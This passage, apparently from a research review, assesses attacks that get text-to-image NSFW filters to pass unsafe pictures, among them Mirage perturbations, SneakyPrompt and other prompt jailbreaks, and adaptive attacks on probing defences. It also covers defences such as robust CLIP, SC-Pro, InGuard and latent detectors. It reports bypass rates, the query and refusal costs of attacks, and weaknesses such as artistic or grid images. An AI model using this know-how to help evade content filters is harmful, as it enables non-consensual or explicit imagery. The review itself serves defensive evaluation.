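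With transfer alone, avoiding blocked concepts in the public encoder's space raised the bypass rate for picture targets by only three percentage points against Stable Diffusion's checker and didn't help against the other two. It helped more in combination with queries. When Shi and colleagues added the same query stage to the earlier adapter attack, which isn't designed to avoid those concepts, that attack bypassed the three checkers for 54.5%, 4.0% and 23.5% of picture targets. Mirage reached 80.0%, 18.5% and 43.5%.

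It's less clear whether the queries help by finding better perturbations or simply by giving the attacker more chances. If each query had an independent 7.5% chance of passing Stable Diffusion's checker, 79% of targets would pass at least once in 20 tries, after an average of 8.0 queries, close to the reported 80.0% and 8.1. For the vision transformer and NudeNet, the same calculation predicts 10% and 26%, well below the reported rates, but those predictions are based on only one and three successes out of 200. Shi and colleagues report no control that resubmits the same picture with new starting noise, so their results can't distinguish the effect of searching from that of retrying.

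The perturbation limit mattered much less. Shi and colleagues tried limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. For picture targets, the bypass rate against Stable Diffusion's checker rose from 72.0% at the smallest limit to 81.5% at the largest, while the rate against the vision transformer fell from 20.0% to 18.0%. The rates against NudeNet at the three limits were 45.0%, 43.5% and 51.0%. No rate for text targets changed by more than five percentage points. Forcing attackers to use fainter perturbations within this range therefore wouldn't protect a service much.

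More knowledge of the generator didn't consistently help either. When Shi and colleagues gave the attacker a copy of the whole image adapter on SDXL instead of just an encoder, the bypass rate against the vision transformer for picture targets fell from 28.0% to 20.5%.

### The cost of being refused

Even with a limit of 20 queries per target, most queries can end in refusals. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with picture targets, the published averages imply about 12 refusals for every bypass of Stable Diffusion's checker, 33 for NudeNet and 96 for the vision transformer. These figures include the 20 refusals for each target that never got through. If a service closed an account after five refusals, the attacker would use up two or three accounts per bypass of Stable Diffusion's checker and about 19 per bypass of the vision transformer.

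Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count refusals separately for this reason. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

> Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter blocks, c_0 is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a blocked one. Their main example is an attacker trying to post NSFW pictures on a social network. Harmless uploads cost next to nothing, since Facebook lets users add 1,000 pictures to an album at once, but a blocked upload may cost the attacker the account.

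They counted total and blocked queries for existing attacks that see only a classifier's decision, using an ordinary object classifier and treating the original label as the one that triggers a block. About half or more of each attack's queries were blocked. RayS needed the fewest queries, a median of 328 to reach an L∞ distance of 8/255, and 244 of them were blocked. HopSkipJump needed 3,591, with 1,789 blocked. These attacks perturb the image that the classifier examines, so the figures are more relevant to upload filters than to generators.

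Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to make fewer blocked queries, though this required more unblocked ones. The redesigned attacks cut blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One version of HopSkipJump cut them by a factor of at most 1.8 while making 350 to 1,400 times as many unblocked queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes such attacks for disregarding the number of unblocked queries, which can reach millions for every hundred blocked. A provider that limits total uploads as well as refusals would make this strategy much less attractive.

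Debenedetti and colleagues also used their version of RayS to evade a commercial black-box NSFW detector, with 2.2 times fewer blocked queries than the original RayS needed. Small pixel changes can therefore fool a commercial classifier even when the attacker sees only its decisions, not its gradients.

### Attacks that change only the words

Many attacks on hosted generators use only text prompts. Chen and colleagues report that 84.0% of their OptJail prompts got past DALL·E 3's unknown filters, although the prompts were optimised on a different system. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a maximum success rate of 74.47% for prompts that people can write by hand. That test used Stable Diffusion with Q16 as the checker, and a prompt counted as successful if any of four images got through. In *Transstratal Adversarial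 Attack*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that pass several layers of filtering at once and report an average success rate of 85.6% across 14 models and 17 safety modules.

These rates are not directly comparable with Mirage's. The DALL·E 3 figure is a bypass rate, so it includes harmless images that passed. The low-effort figure is based on up to four images per prompt, while Mirage's is based on up to 20 queries and requires the image to resemble a target. The starting requests differ in how explicit they are, and the filters range from a published checker to whatever filters OpenAI was running at the time. The rewritten prompts also have no perturbation limit comparable to Mirage's.

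Shi and colleagues made one direct comparison, running SneakyPrompt on the same text targets, generator and checkers as Mirage. SneakyPrompt succeeded for 39%, 51% and 26% of targets against the three checkers, and Mirage for 84%, 80% and 84%. SneakyPrompt needed 36 to 40 queries on average, and Mirage two to four. Mirage beat only one prompt attack, a 2023 method that could change at most four words, so the comparison doesn't show that image attacks work better than prompt attacks. Newer methods rewrite whole sentences, and OptJail did far better than SneakyPrompt against the language-model filters in Chen and colleagues' tests.

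### Errors without an attack

Filters also make mistakes on ordinary pictures, and a bypass rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often they do. In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's checker recognised sexual content with an F1 score of 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on generated ones.

An F1 score doesn't give the miss rate directly, because it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of unsafe images caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. If the checker made equally many misses and false alarms, it would miss 17% of the real unsafe images and 27% of the generated ones. Other mixes of errors could produce the same scores with miss rates of up to 29% and 43%. At a miss rate of 27%, at least one of four unsafe images would get past the checker about 72% of the time if misses were independent. In practice, misses tend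 to cluster on certain kinds of image, so the figure would depend on the request.

The LAION detector and NudeNet also did worse on generated images, falling from 0.783 to 0.678 and from 0.650 to 0.596 on sexual content. But MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815, and LLaVA rose from 0.674 to 0.866. The choice of training images probably explains part of the decline.

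Qu and colleagues found that many of the generated images the classifiers missed showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and that others were grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they made artistic and grid versions of real unsafe photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations. NudeNet, the LAION detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid gained more tiles. The sample is small, but it shows that a picture can evade these classifiers without an optimised perturbation.

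The baseline also depends on the pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker passed only 4.5% of outputs in Mirage's simplest version with picture targets, far below the 27% estimated above. An evaluator should therefore measure ordinary errors on the same requests as the attack, rather than using a miss rate from a general benchmark.

### Do real attackers need gradients?

Some security researchers doubt that gradient attacks matter much outside the laboratory. Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and academia, summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". They couldn't identify a single attacker who did, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers usually attack a stand-alone model, while real adversaries face a system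 whose workings they can't see. Like Gilmer and colleagues, it also objects to the assumption that changes must be invisible.

Much of this evidence comes from network security, and only part of it carries over to images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons why gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors: attackers don't have the model's gradients, outsiders can't easily query the model, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so attackers can't change them freely. The first reason applies to private image checkers but not to published ones. The second is much weaker for images because anyone with an account can upload a picture and see whether it stays up. The third hardly applies because an attacker can change almost any colour value without spoiling the picture.

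The effort involved is a better reason to doubt that attackers will use perturbations. They can write prompts by hand without any expertise, or keep trying until the filter makes an ordinary error. They have little reason to compute a perturbation unless the operator has blocked these easier methods or they need one particular picture to pass.

But a gradient test doesn't have to imitate a typical attacker to be useful. In UnsafeBench, projected gradient descent exposed a weakness in the conventional classifiers that neither an accuracy test nor a random-noise test would have revealed. Attackers may also find such failures without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an adversary could try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same strategy with a less efficient search. Debenedetti and colleagues evaded a commercial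 NSFW detector with this kind of search, which shows that it can work on images.

The two positions concern different questions. How often gradient attacks occur should influence how an operator divides a budget between, for example, prompt filtering and robust classifiers. It doesn't affect whether the classifier has the weakness, which an operator needs to know before relying on that classifier alone.

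*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It classifies academics' tests on production systems separately, because they show that an attack is possible but not that anyone with a harmful motive would choose it. The DALL·E 3 and commercial-detector tests are of this kind, as are the trials that Mustafa and colleagues ran on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen.

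Qu and colleagues cite the AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread widely online in January 2024 as an example of the harm such images cause. They don't attribute the incident to an adversarial perturbation. Incident records may undercount perturbation attacks, because a picture that fools the filter appears in its log as safe. If someone later reports the picture, a moderator can see that the filter failed but may have no reason to look for a faint perturbation.

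## Trials of defences

An operator can defend against these attacks by replacing the checker's encoder with one trained on perturbed images, running the checker on several variations of each picture, looking for unsafe content before the picture is finished, or steering the generator away from such content. Researchers have tried all four defences on NSFW content. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence, so the trials that include an adaptive attack deserve the most weight.

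### Training an encoder on perturbed images

To make CLIP's vectors harder to move with faint changes, Croce and colleagues used a training method called FARE. It starts with two copies of CLIP's image encoder. One copy, φ_orig, stays fixed. Training adjusts the weights of the other, φ, to make the following quantity small across many pictures x:

> max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

For each picture, FARE first searches for the perturbation δ that moves φ's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture. It then changes φ's weights to bring the two vectors closer together. The target is always the original CLIP vector, so FARE needs no labels and the new encoder stays compatible with CLIP's text encoder. An operator can therefore put the new encoder into an existing CLIP-based system. Croce and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs with δ limited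 to 4/255.

They tested the result with the nearest-image detector described earlier, using the same grey-box attack and the same limit of 8/255.

| Pictures and verdict | Attack? | Standard CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, labelled unsafe | No | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Unsafe, labelled unsafe | Yes | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Safe, labelled safe | No | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Safe, labelled safe | Yes | 1.0% | 50.6% |
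| Safe, labelled unsafe | No | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Safe, labelled unsafe | Yes | 89.2% | 34.2% |

The improvement on unsafe pictures was large, and accuracy on unperturbed pictures hardly changed. But the share of ordinary safe pictures labelled unsafe rose from 4.0% to 7.2%. The accuracy figures don't reflect this increase because fewer safe pictures were put in the "suggestive" buffer class.

The fine-tuned encoder gave weaker protection when the attacker pushed safe pictures towards the unsafe class. It classified only about half of them correctly and labelled a third unsafe, so it would give limited help against someone who spreads perturbed pictures to trigger refusals.

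The choice of training target also matters. A second method, which trains CLIP to predict ImageNet's object labels for adversarially perturbed images, detected 70.4% of perturbed unsafe pictures but only 79.0% of unperturbed ones. ImageNet's categories have little to do with nudity, so this training probably removes some of the information the detector needs.

The NSFW test used a single perturbation size, twice the training limit. It therefore went beyond the changes used in training, but it cannot show how fast detection falls as perturbations grow. Robustness also varied with the type of attack and the task. On one set of image-similarity judgements, the fine-tuned encoder was right 74.3% of the time under an L∞ attack and 66.1% under an L2 attack. On a second set, the figures were 19.0% and 6.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Croce and colleagues checked for faulty attacks on similarity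 judgements, but not on NSFW detection. An attacker who knew the stored pictures could also target a particular safe one, and might do better than the attacker in this test.

Croce and colleagues also combined the fine-tuned encoder with the LAION NSFW detector in a test with only safe and unsafe classes. Under attack, the LAION detector alone caught 28.2% of unsafe pictures, the fine-tuned encoder alone caught 82.8%, and the pair caught 91.0%. These results fit a rule that blocks a picture if either detector flags it. Such a rule would catch about 88% if the two detectors failed independently. However, a white-box attacker can reduce the LAION detector's accuracy to zero, and the pair would then be about as good as the fine-tuned encoder alone.

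The combination makes false alarms more common. Without an attack, the pair flagged 10.4% of safe pictures, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone. Under attack, the pair passed only 9.3% of safe pictures, because an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling either one.

### Probing around an input

An attack on a generator may work with one starting latent and fail with another. *SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training-free defence based on this fragility, called Spherical or Circular Probing. The service generates the requested picture and 15 variations of it, an ordinary checker labels all 16, and the request passes only if the share of "safe" labels exceeds a threshold.

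To make the variations, the software slightly changes the conditioning vectors, the starting latent or, in image editing, the encoded form of the uploaded picture. Spherical probing replaces the chosen vector λ with

> λ + η · √d · n/‖n‖,

where n is a random direction, d is the number of entries in λ, and η sets the size of the change. All the variations lie at the same distance from the original. Park and colleagues used η = 0.15 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so each change to a starting latent is about 15% as long as the latent itself. Circular probing instead picks a random plane and takes 16 evenly spaced points on a circle that passes through the original. It examines one plane closely, while spherical probing samples many directions once each.

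The table gives bypass rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with spherical probing of the conditioning vectors. Each set has 200 prompts.

| Checker | Harmless prompts | SneakyPrompt | I2P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 98.7% | 67.3% | 48.7% | 30.3% |
| The same, with probing | 88.7% | 18.7% | 12.3% | 2.8% |
| MultiHeaded | 98.8% | 63.0% | 50.8% | 19.5% |
| The same, with probing | 97.5% | 38.7% | 24.5% | 6.3% |
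| Q16 | 91.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| The same, with probing | 86.0% | 53.2% | 74.5% | 64.3% |

(The appendix describes the harmless captions as having an NSFW score above 0.99, which is probably a slip, since the checkers passed nearly all the resulting pictures.)

Probing can't make up for a checker that doesn't recognise the content. The I2P prompts in this test were sexual, a category Q16 does not cover, and about three quarters still passed. Probing also helped less on SDXL, cutting SneakyPrompt's bypass rate against Stable Diffusion's checker from 69.0% to 45.5%. In image editing, circular probing of the uploaded picture cut MMA-Diffusion's bypass rate against that checker from 79.2% to 8.2%, though the test had only 61 pictures.

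This design almost inevitably causes more false alarms. If each picture from a harmless prompt had an independent 1.3% chance of being blocked, at least one of 16 would be blocked about 19% of the time. The threshold lets an operator tolerate a few blocks, but doing so lets more attacks through. Park and colleagues chose thresholds that passed at least 85% of harmless prompts.

Generating every picture 16 times also makes the defence slow. It took 65.27 seconds per request on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre graphics card. A faster version takes 2.48 seconds because it makes the variations with a one-step model, a generator trained to imitate the full one in a single denoising step. With this version and Stable Diffusion's checker, the bypass rate for SneakyPrompt was 32.5%, still far below the rate with the checker alone. For I2P it was 54.8%, slightly higher than without probing. The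 faster version checks only the one-step model's pictures, but the user receives one from the full model, so a service should check that final picture too.

An alternative that needs even less compute is to add noise to the finished image several times and recheck it, without any further generation. Park and colleagues report that this cut SneakyPrompt's bypass rate to 37.0%, achieving over 60% of the reduction that full probing did.

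They also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimises the average result over many random variations. The table shows the results of adapting SneakyPrompt to each kind of probing.

| Prompts optimised against | Checker alone | Spherical probing | Circular probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 67.3% | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| Spherical probing | 93.1% | 59.8% | 53.9% |
| Circular probing | 85.0% | 38.3% | 51.7% |

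Park and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective. It does stop many prompts that would pass the checker alone, but adapted prompts more than tripled its bypass rate, from 18.3% to 59.8%, close to the 67.3% that the original attack achieved with no probing defence in place. Finding 200 adapted prompts took seven days on one V100, or about 50 minutes per prompt, which would discourage a casual user more than a determined one. Some of these prompts may have passed because their images were harmless, as nobody judged the content separately.

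When aimed at spherical probing, the adaptive version of MMA-Diffusion got past the unprotected checker only 6.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary version. The optimisation had clearly failed, so the adaptive version's 1.6% bypass rate against spherical probing isn't evidence that the defence is robust. An attacker would use the ordinary version, which got past the defence 24.6% of the time.

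### Detection during generation

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, proposed In-Generation Detection (IGD), which stops an unsafe picture before it is complete. A small five-layer classifier checks the noise that the generator predicts at step 5 of 50. A disguised prompt may have an innocent-looking text embedding, but it still has to steer the generator towards an unsafe picture, and the predicted noise should reflect that.

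Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. None of the training prompts were adversarial. In tests with equal numbers of unsafe prompts and captions, accuracy was 90.96% for ordinary I2P prompts and 93.94% for a set made up mostly of adversarial prompts from five existing attacks. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, the detector wrongly flagged 26.12% of captions in the first test and 7.44% in the second. The second test may not be harder, even though most of its unsafe prompts are adversarial, because it covers only sexual content, while the first also includes categories such as self-harm and harassment.

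The best of seven text filters averaged only 64.97% accuracy, but thresholds could explain most of the shortfall. GuardT2I, for example, was 65.20% accurate on the adversarial set. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe prompt above a random harmless one, was 96.88%, compared with 98.07% for IGD. GuardT2I therefore ranked the prompts almost as well as IGD and mainly needed a different threshold.

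A more serious problem is that every I2P prompt is labelled unsafe, whatever picture it produces. Han and Lee found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no defence produced unsafe pictures for only 41% of the prompts in an I2P test set of the same size and mix of categories. IGD's accuracy implies that it flagged at least 82% of its I2P prompts. If the two sets behave alike, at least half of these "correct" detections were of prompts whose pictures an image checker would have passed. The classifier may have partly learned to distinguish I2P's style of prompt from plain photo captions.

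The latent detector in *InGuard* works later, 44% to 50% of the way through denoising, so blocking a request saves at least half the steps. Its input is an estimate of the finished latent. Alibaba's researchers first trained the detector on latents of ordinary photographs, to produce features similar to those a fixed image network extracted from the photographs. They then trained it on labelled latents from generated pictures. On five recent generators, its average F1 score was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of an image classifier applied to the finished picture.

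The complete InGuard system also includes a prompt classifier and a component that edits the embeddings of risky prompts. The table compares it with a conventional text filter and image classifier, and gives each result as a range across the five generators. A harmless request counts as disturbed if the system blocks it or noticeably changes the meaning of the picture.

| | No filter | Text filter and image classifier | InGuard |
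|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with no unsafe picture released | 44.3–56.7% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Harmless requests disturbed | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

The main gain is fewer false alarms, and much of it may come from the prompt classifier and its thresholds. The definition of a harmless request is also narrow, because both the prompt and the unfiltered picture must be safe. Blocking a prompt that is labelled risky but would have produced a safe picture therefore doesn't count as a disturbance, even though the user loses just as much.

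The scores of IGD and InGuard can't be compared directly. Yang and colleagues tested IGD on 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, using captions that are mostly far from any safety boundary. Alibaba's harmless prompts include some written to fall close to it, so InGuard's false-alarm figures are more realistic. The evidence on disguised prompts is stronger for IGD, although none of the attacks targeted it. The Alibaba team lists making InGuard robust to adversarial rewriting as a next step.

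### Steering the generator with reinforcement learning

A service can try to turn the picture into a safe one instead of refusing the request. Han and Lee train a small network, the controller, to adjust the generator's noise predictions while leaving the generator's weights unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller acts every five steps.

At each of these steps, the generator makes three predictions, one with the user's prompt (ε_c), one with an empty prompt (ε_∅) and one with a prompt naming unsafe content (ε_u). For each entry, the software compares the user's pull, ε_c − ε_∅, with the unsafe pull, ε_u − ε_∅. If both have the same sign and the unsafe pull is not negligible, the correction d is the smaller of the two in size, with that sign. Otherwise d is zero. The denoising step then uses

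> ε_new = ε_base − 3·a·d,

where ε_base is the usual guided prediction and a, between 0 and 1, is the strength the controller chooses. Suppose the user's pull on an entry is 0.3, the unsafe pull is 0.2 and a is 0.5. The software subtracts 0.3. If the user's pull had been negative, it would have left the entry alone.

The controller learns by reinforcement learning, trying different intervention strengths and receiving numerical rewards. During generation, its reward depends on how much the estimated unsafe score changes, with penalties for strong interventions and for straying from the original path. At the end, it receives a reward for a picture that is attractive, matches the prompt and is safe.

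The table shows the share of unsafe pictures. The adversarial prompts come from four existing attacks.

| Generator | Prompts | No defence | SAFREE | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Ordinary I2P | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Adversarial | 49% | 20% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Ordinary I2P | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Adversarial | 47% | 22% | 20% |
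| Stable Diffusion 3 | Ordinary I2P | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Adversarial | 52% | 23% | 19% |

The controller cuts the share of unsafe pictures by roughly half or more, but it beats SAFREE by at most four percentage points. About one picture in five is still unsafe, so a service would still need to check the finished pictures. The scores come from the same two image checkers that guided the training, which could make the method look better than it is. Han and Lee therefore repeated the test with Q16, which was not used in training, and got similar results.

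The defence reduces image quality less than SAFREE does. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 14.43 to 15.76, compared with 17.12 for SAFREE. Applying the defence at every step instead of every fifth lowered the share of unsafe pictures on ordinary prompts from 21% to 17%, but increased the time per picture from 2.05 to 4.35 seconds.

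### Can an attacker perturb what a latent detector examines?

A latent detector is a neural network, so an attacker who can edit its input should be able to fool it. Han and Lee tested this on the small network that computes the unsafe scores for their controller. They added perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.1 to the latent during denoising.

| Attack | Unsafe latents missed | Unsafe final pictures |
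|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – |
| Aims for an unsafe picture | 9% | 28% |
| Also aims to lower the network's scores | 13% | 31% |
| Also accounts for the controller's response | 17% | 35% |

A "miss" here means that the network's output differs from that of the two image checkers it imitates. The miss rate quadrupled under the strongest attack, so latent detectors are vulnerable to latent perturbations. The perturbations were also tiny. A latent with 16,384 entries of typical size 1 has a length of 128, and the perturbations were limited to less than a thousandth of that. Larger perturbations could do more damage, although Han and Lee describe the network as robust.

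Another test combined a perturbation with a switch from a harmless prompt to an unsafe one partway through generation. With the controller running, the share of unsafe images rose from 19% to 28% when the switch came early and to 48% when it came late, which left fewer steps for correction. With SAFREE, the share exceeded 60% in every case. Because the perturbation was so small, the new prompt probably caused most of the increase.

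Like the stress test of PromptSafe, both tests assume access that a user of a hosted model doesn't have. A more realistic adaptive test would run an existing prompt search against the detector, using the detector's decision to guide the search. The prompt attacks on IGD and on the controller did not do this.

### Why old attacks flatter new defences

An attack usually stops searching once the picture passes, so many successful attacks are barely on the safe side of the checker's boundary. Almost any change to the system can then push them back across it. Probing exploits this, and a new random seed or a slightly different checker might do the same. An attacker who knows about the defence keeps searching until the attack has some margin, which probably explains much of the rise in success rate from 18.3% to 59.8% against spherical probing.

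Old adversarial prompts may also have stopped working for reasons unrelated to the defence. *InGuard*, from Alibaba, tested MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which were optimised on early versions of Stable Diffusion, on five recent generators with no filter. Depending on the generator, 1.2% to 25.5% of the pictures were pornographic, compared with 30.5% to 76.9% for InGuard's own unoptimised sexual prompts, derived from real pictures. On FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, where MMA-Diffusion's rate was 1.2%, a defence that did nothing would appear to stop almost 99% of its prompts.

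An adaptive test can also mislead if the attack is poorly tuned, as the adapted MMA-Diffusion attack was. Testers should first confirm that the adapted attack succeeds against the undefended system at least as often as the ordinary version does. For each defence, they should report the highest success rate of any attack tried, along with the computing time and number of queries it took.

### What false alarms cost

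Most requests to a public service are presumably harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate affects many people. At the rates Park and colleagues measured, a service that received 10,000 requests, including 100 SneakyPrompt attacks, would block about 33 attacks and 132 harmless requests with Stable Diffusion's checker alone. Adding spherical probing would raise those numbers to 81 and 1,122, which is about 20 more harmless requests refused for each additional attack stopped. With MultiHeaded as the checker, probing stops fewer attacks, but the ratio is only about five to one. If attacks were ten times rarer, both ratios would be roughly ten times higher.

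False alarms also limit what a service can do about repeated refusals. Suspending an account after five blocked requests would hinder an attacker considerably, as the figures for Mirage showed. But if 11.3% of harmless requests were blocked at random, about 7% of ordinary users would reach five refusals within 20 requests. With Stable Diffusion's checker alone, fewer than one in 100,000 would. Real false alarms cluster on certain subjects, as with the swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump, so some users would reach the limit much sooner and others would never reach it.

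Editing a request instead of refusing it reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In its test, InGuard's embedding editor turned 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures into safe ones, depending on the generator. It also changed the meaning of 1.2% to 7.5% of the harmless pictures it handled. A user may not realise that a filter altered the picture, and so has less reason to complain or rephrase than after a refusal.
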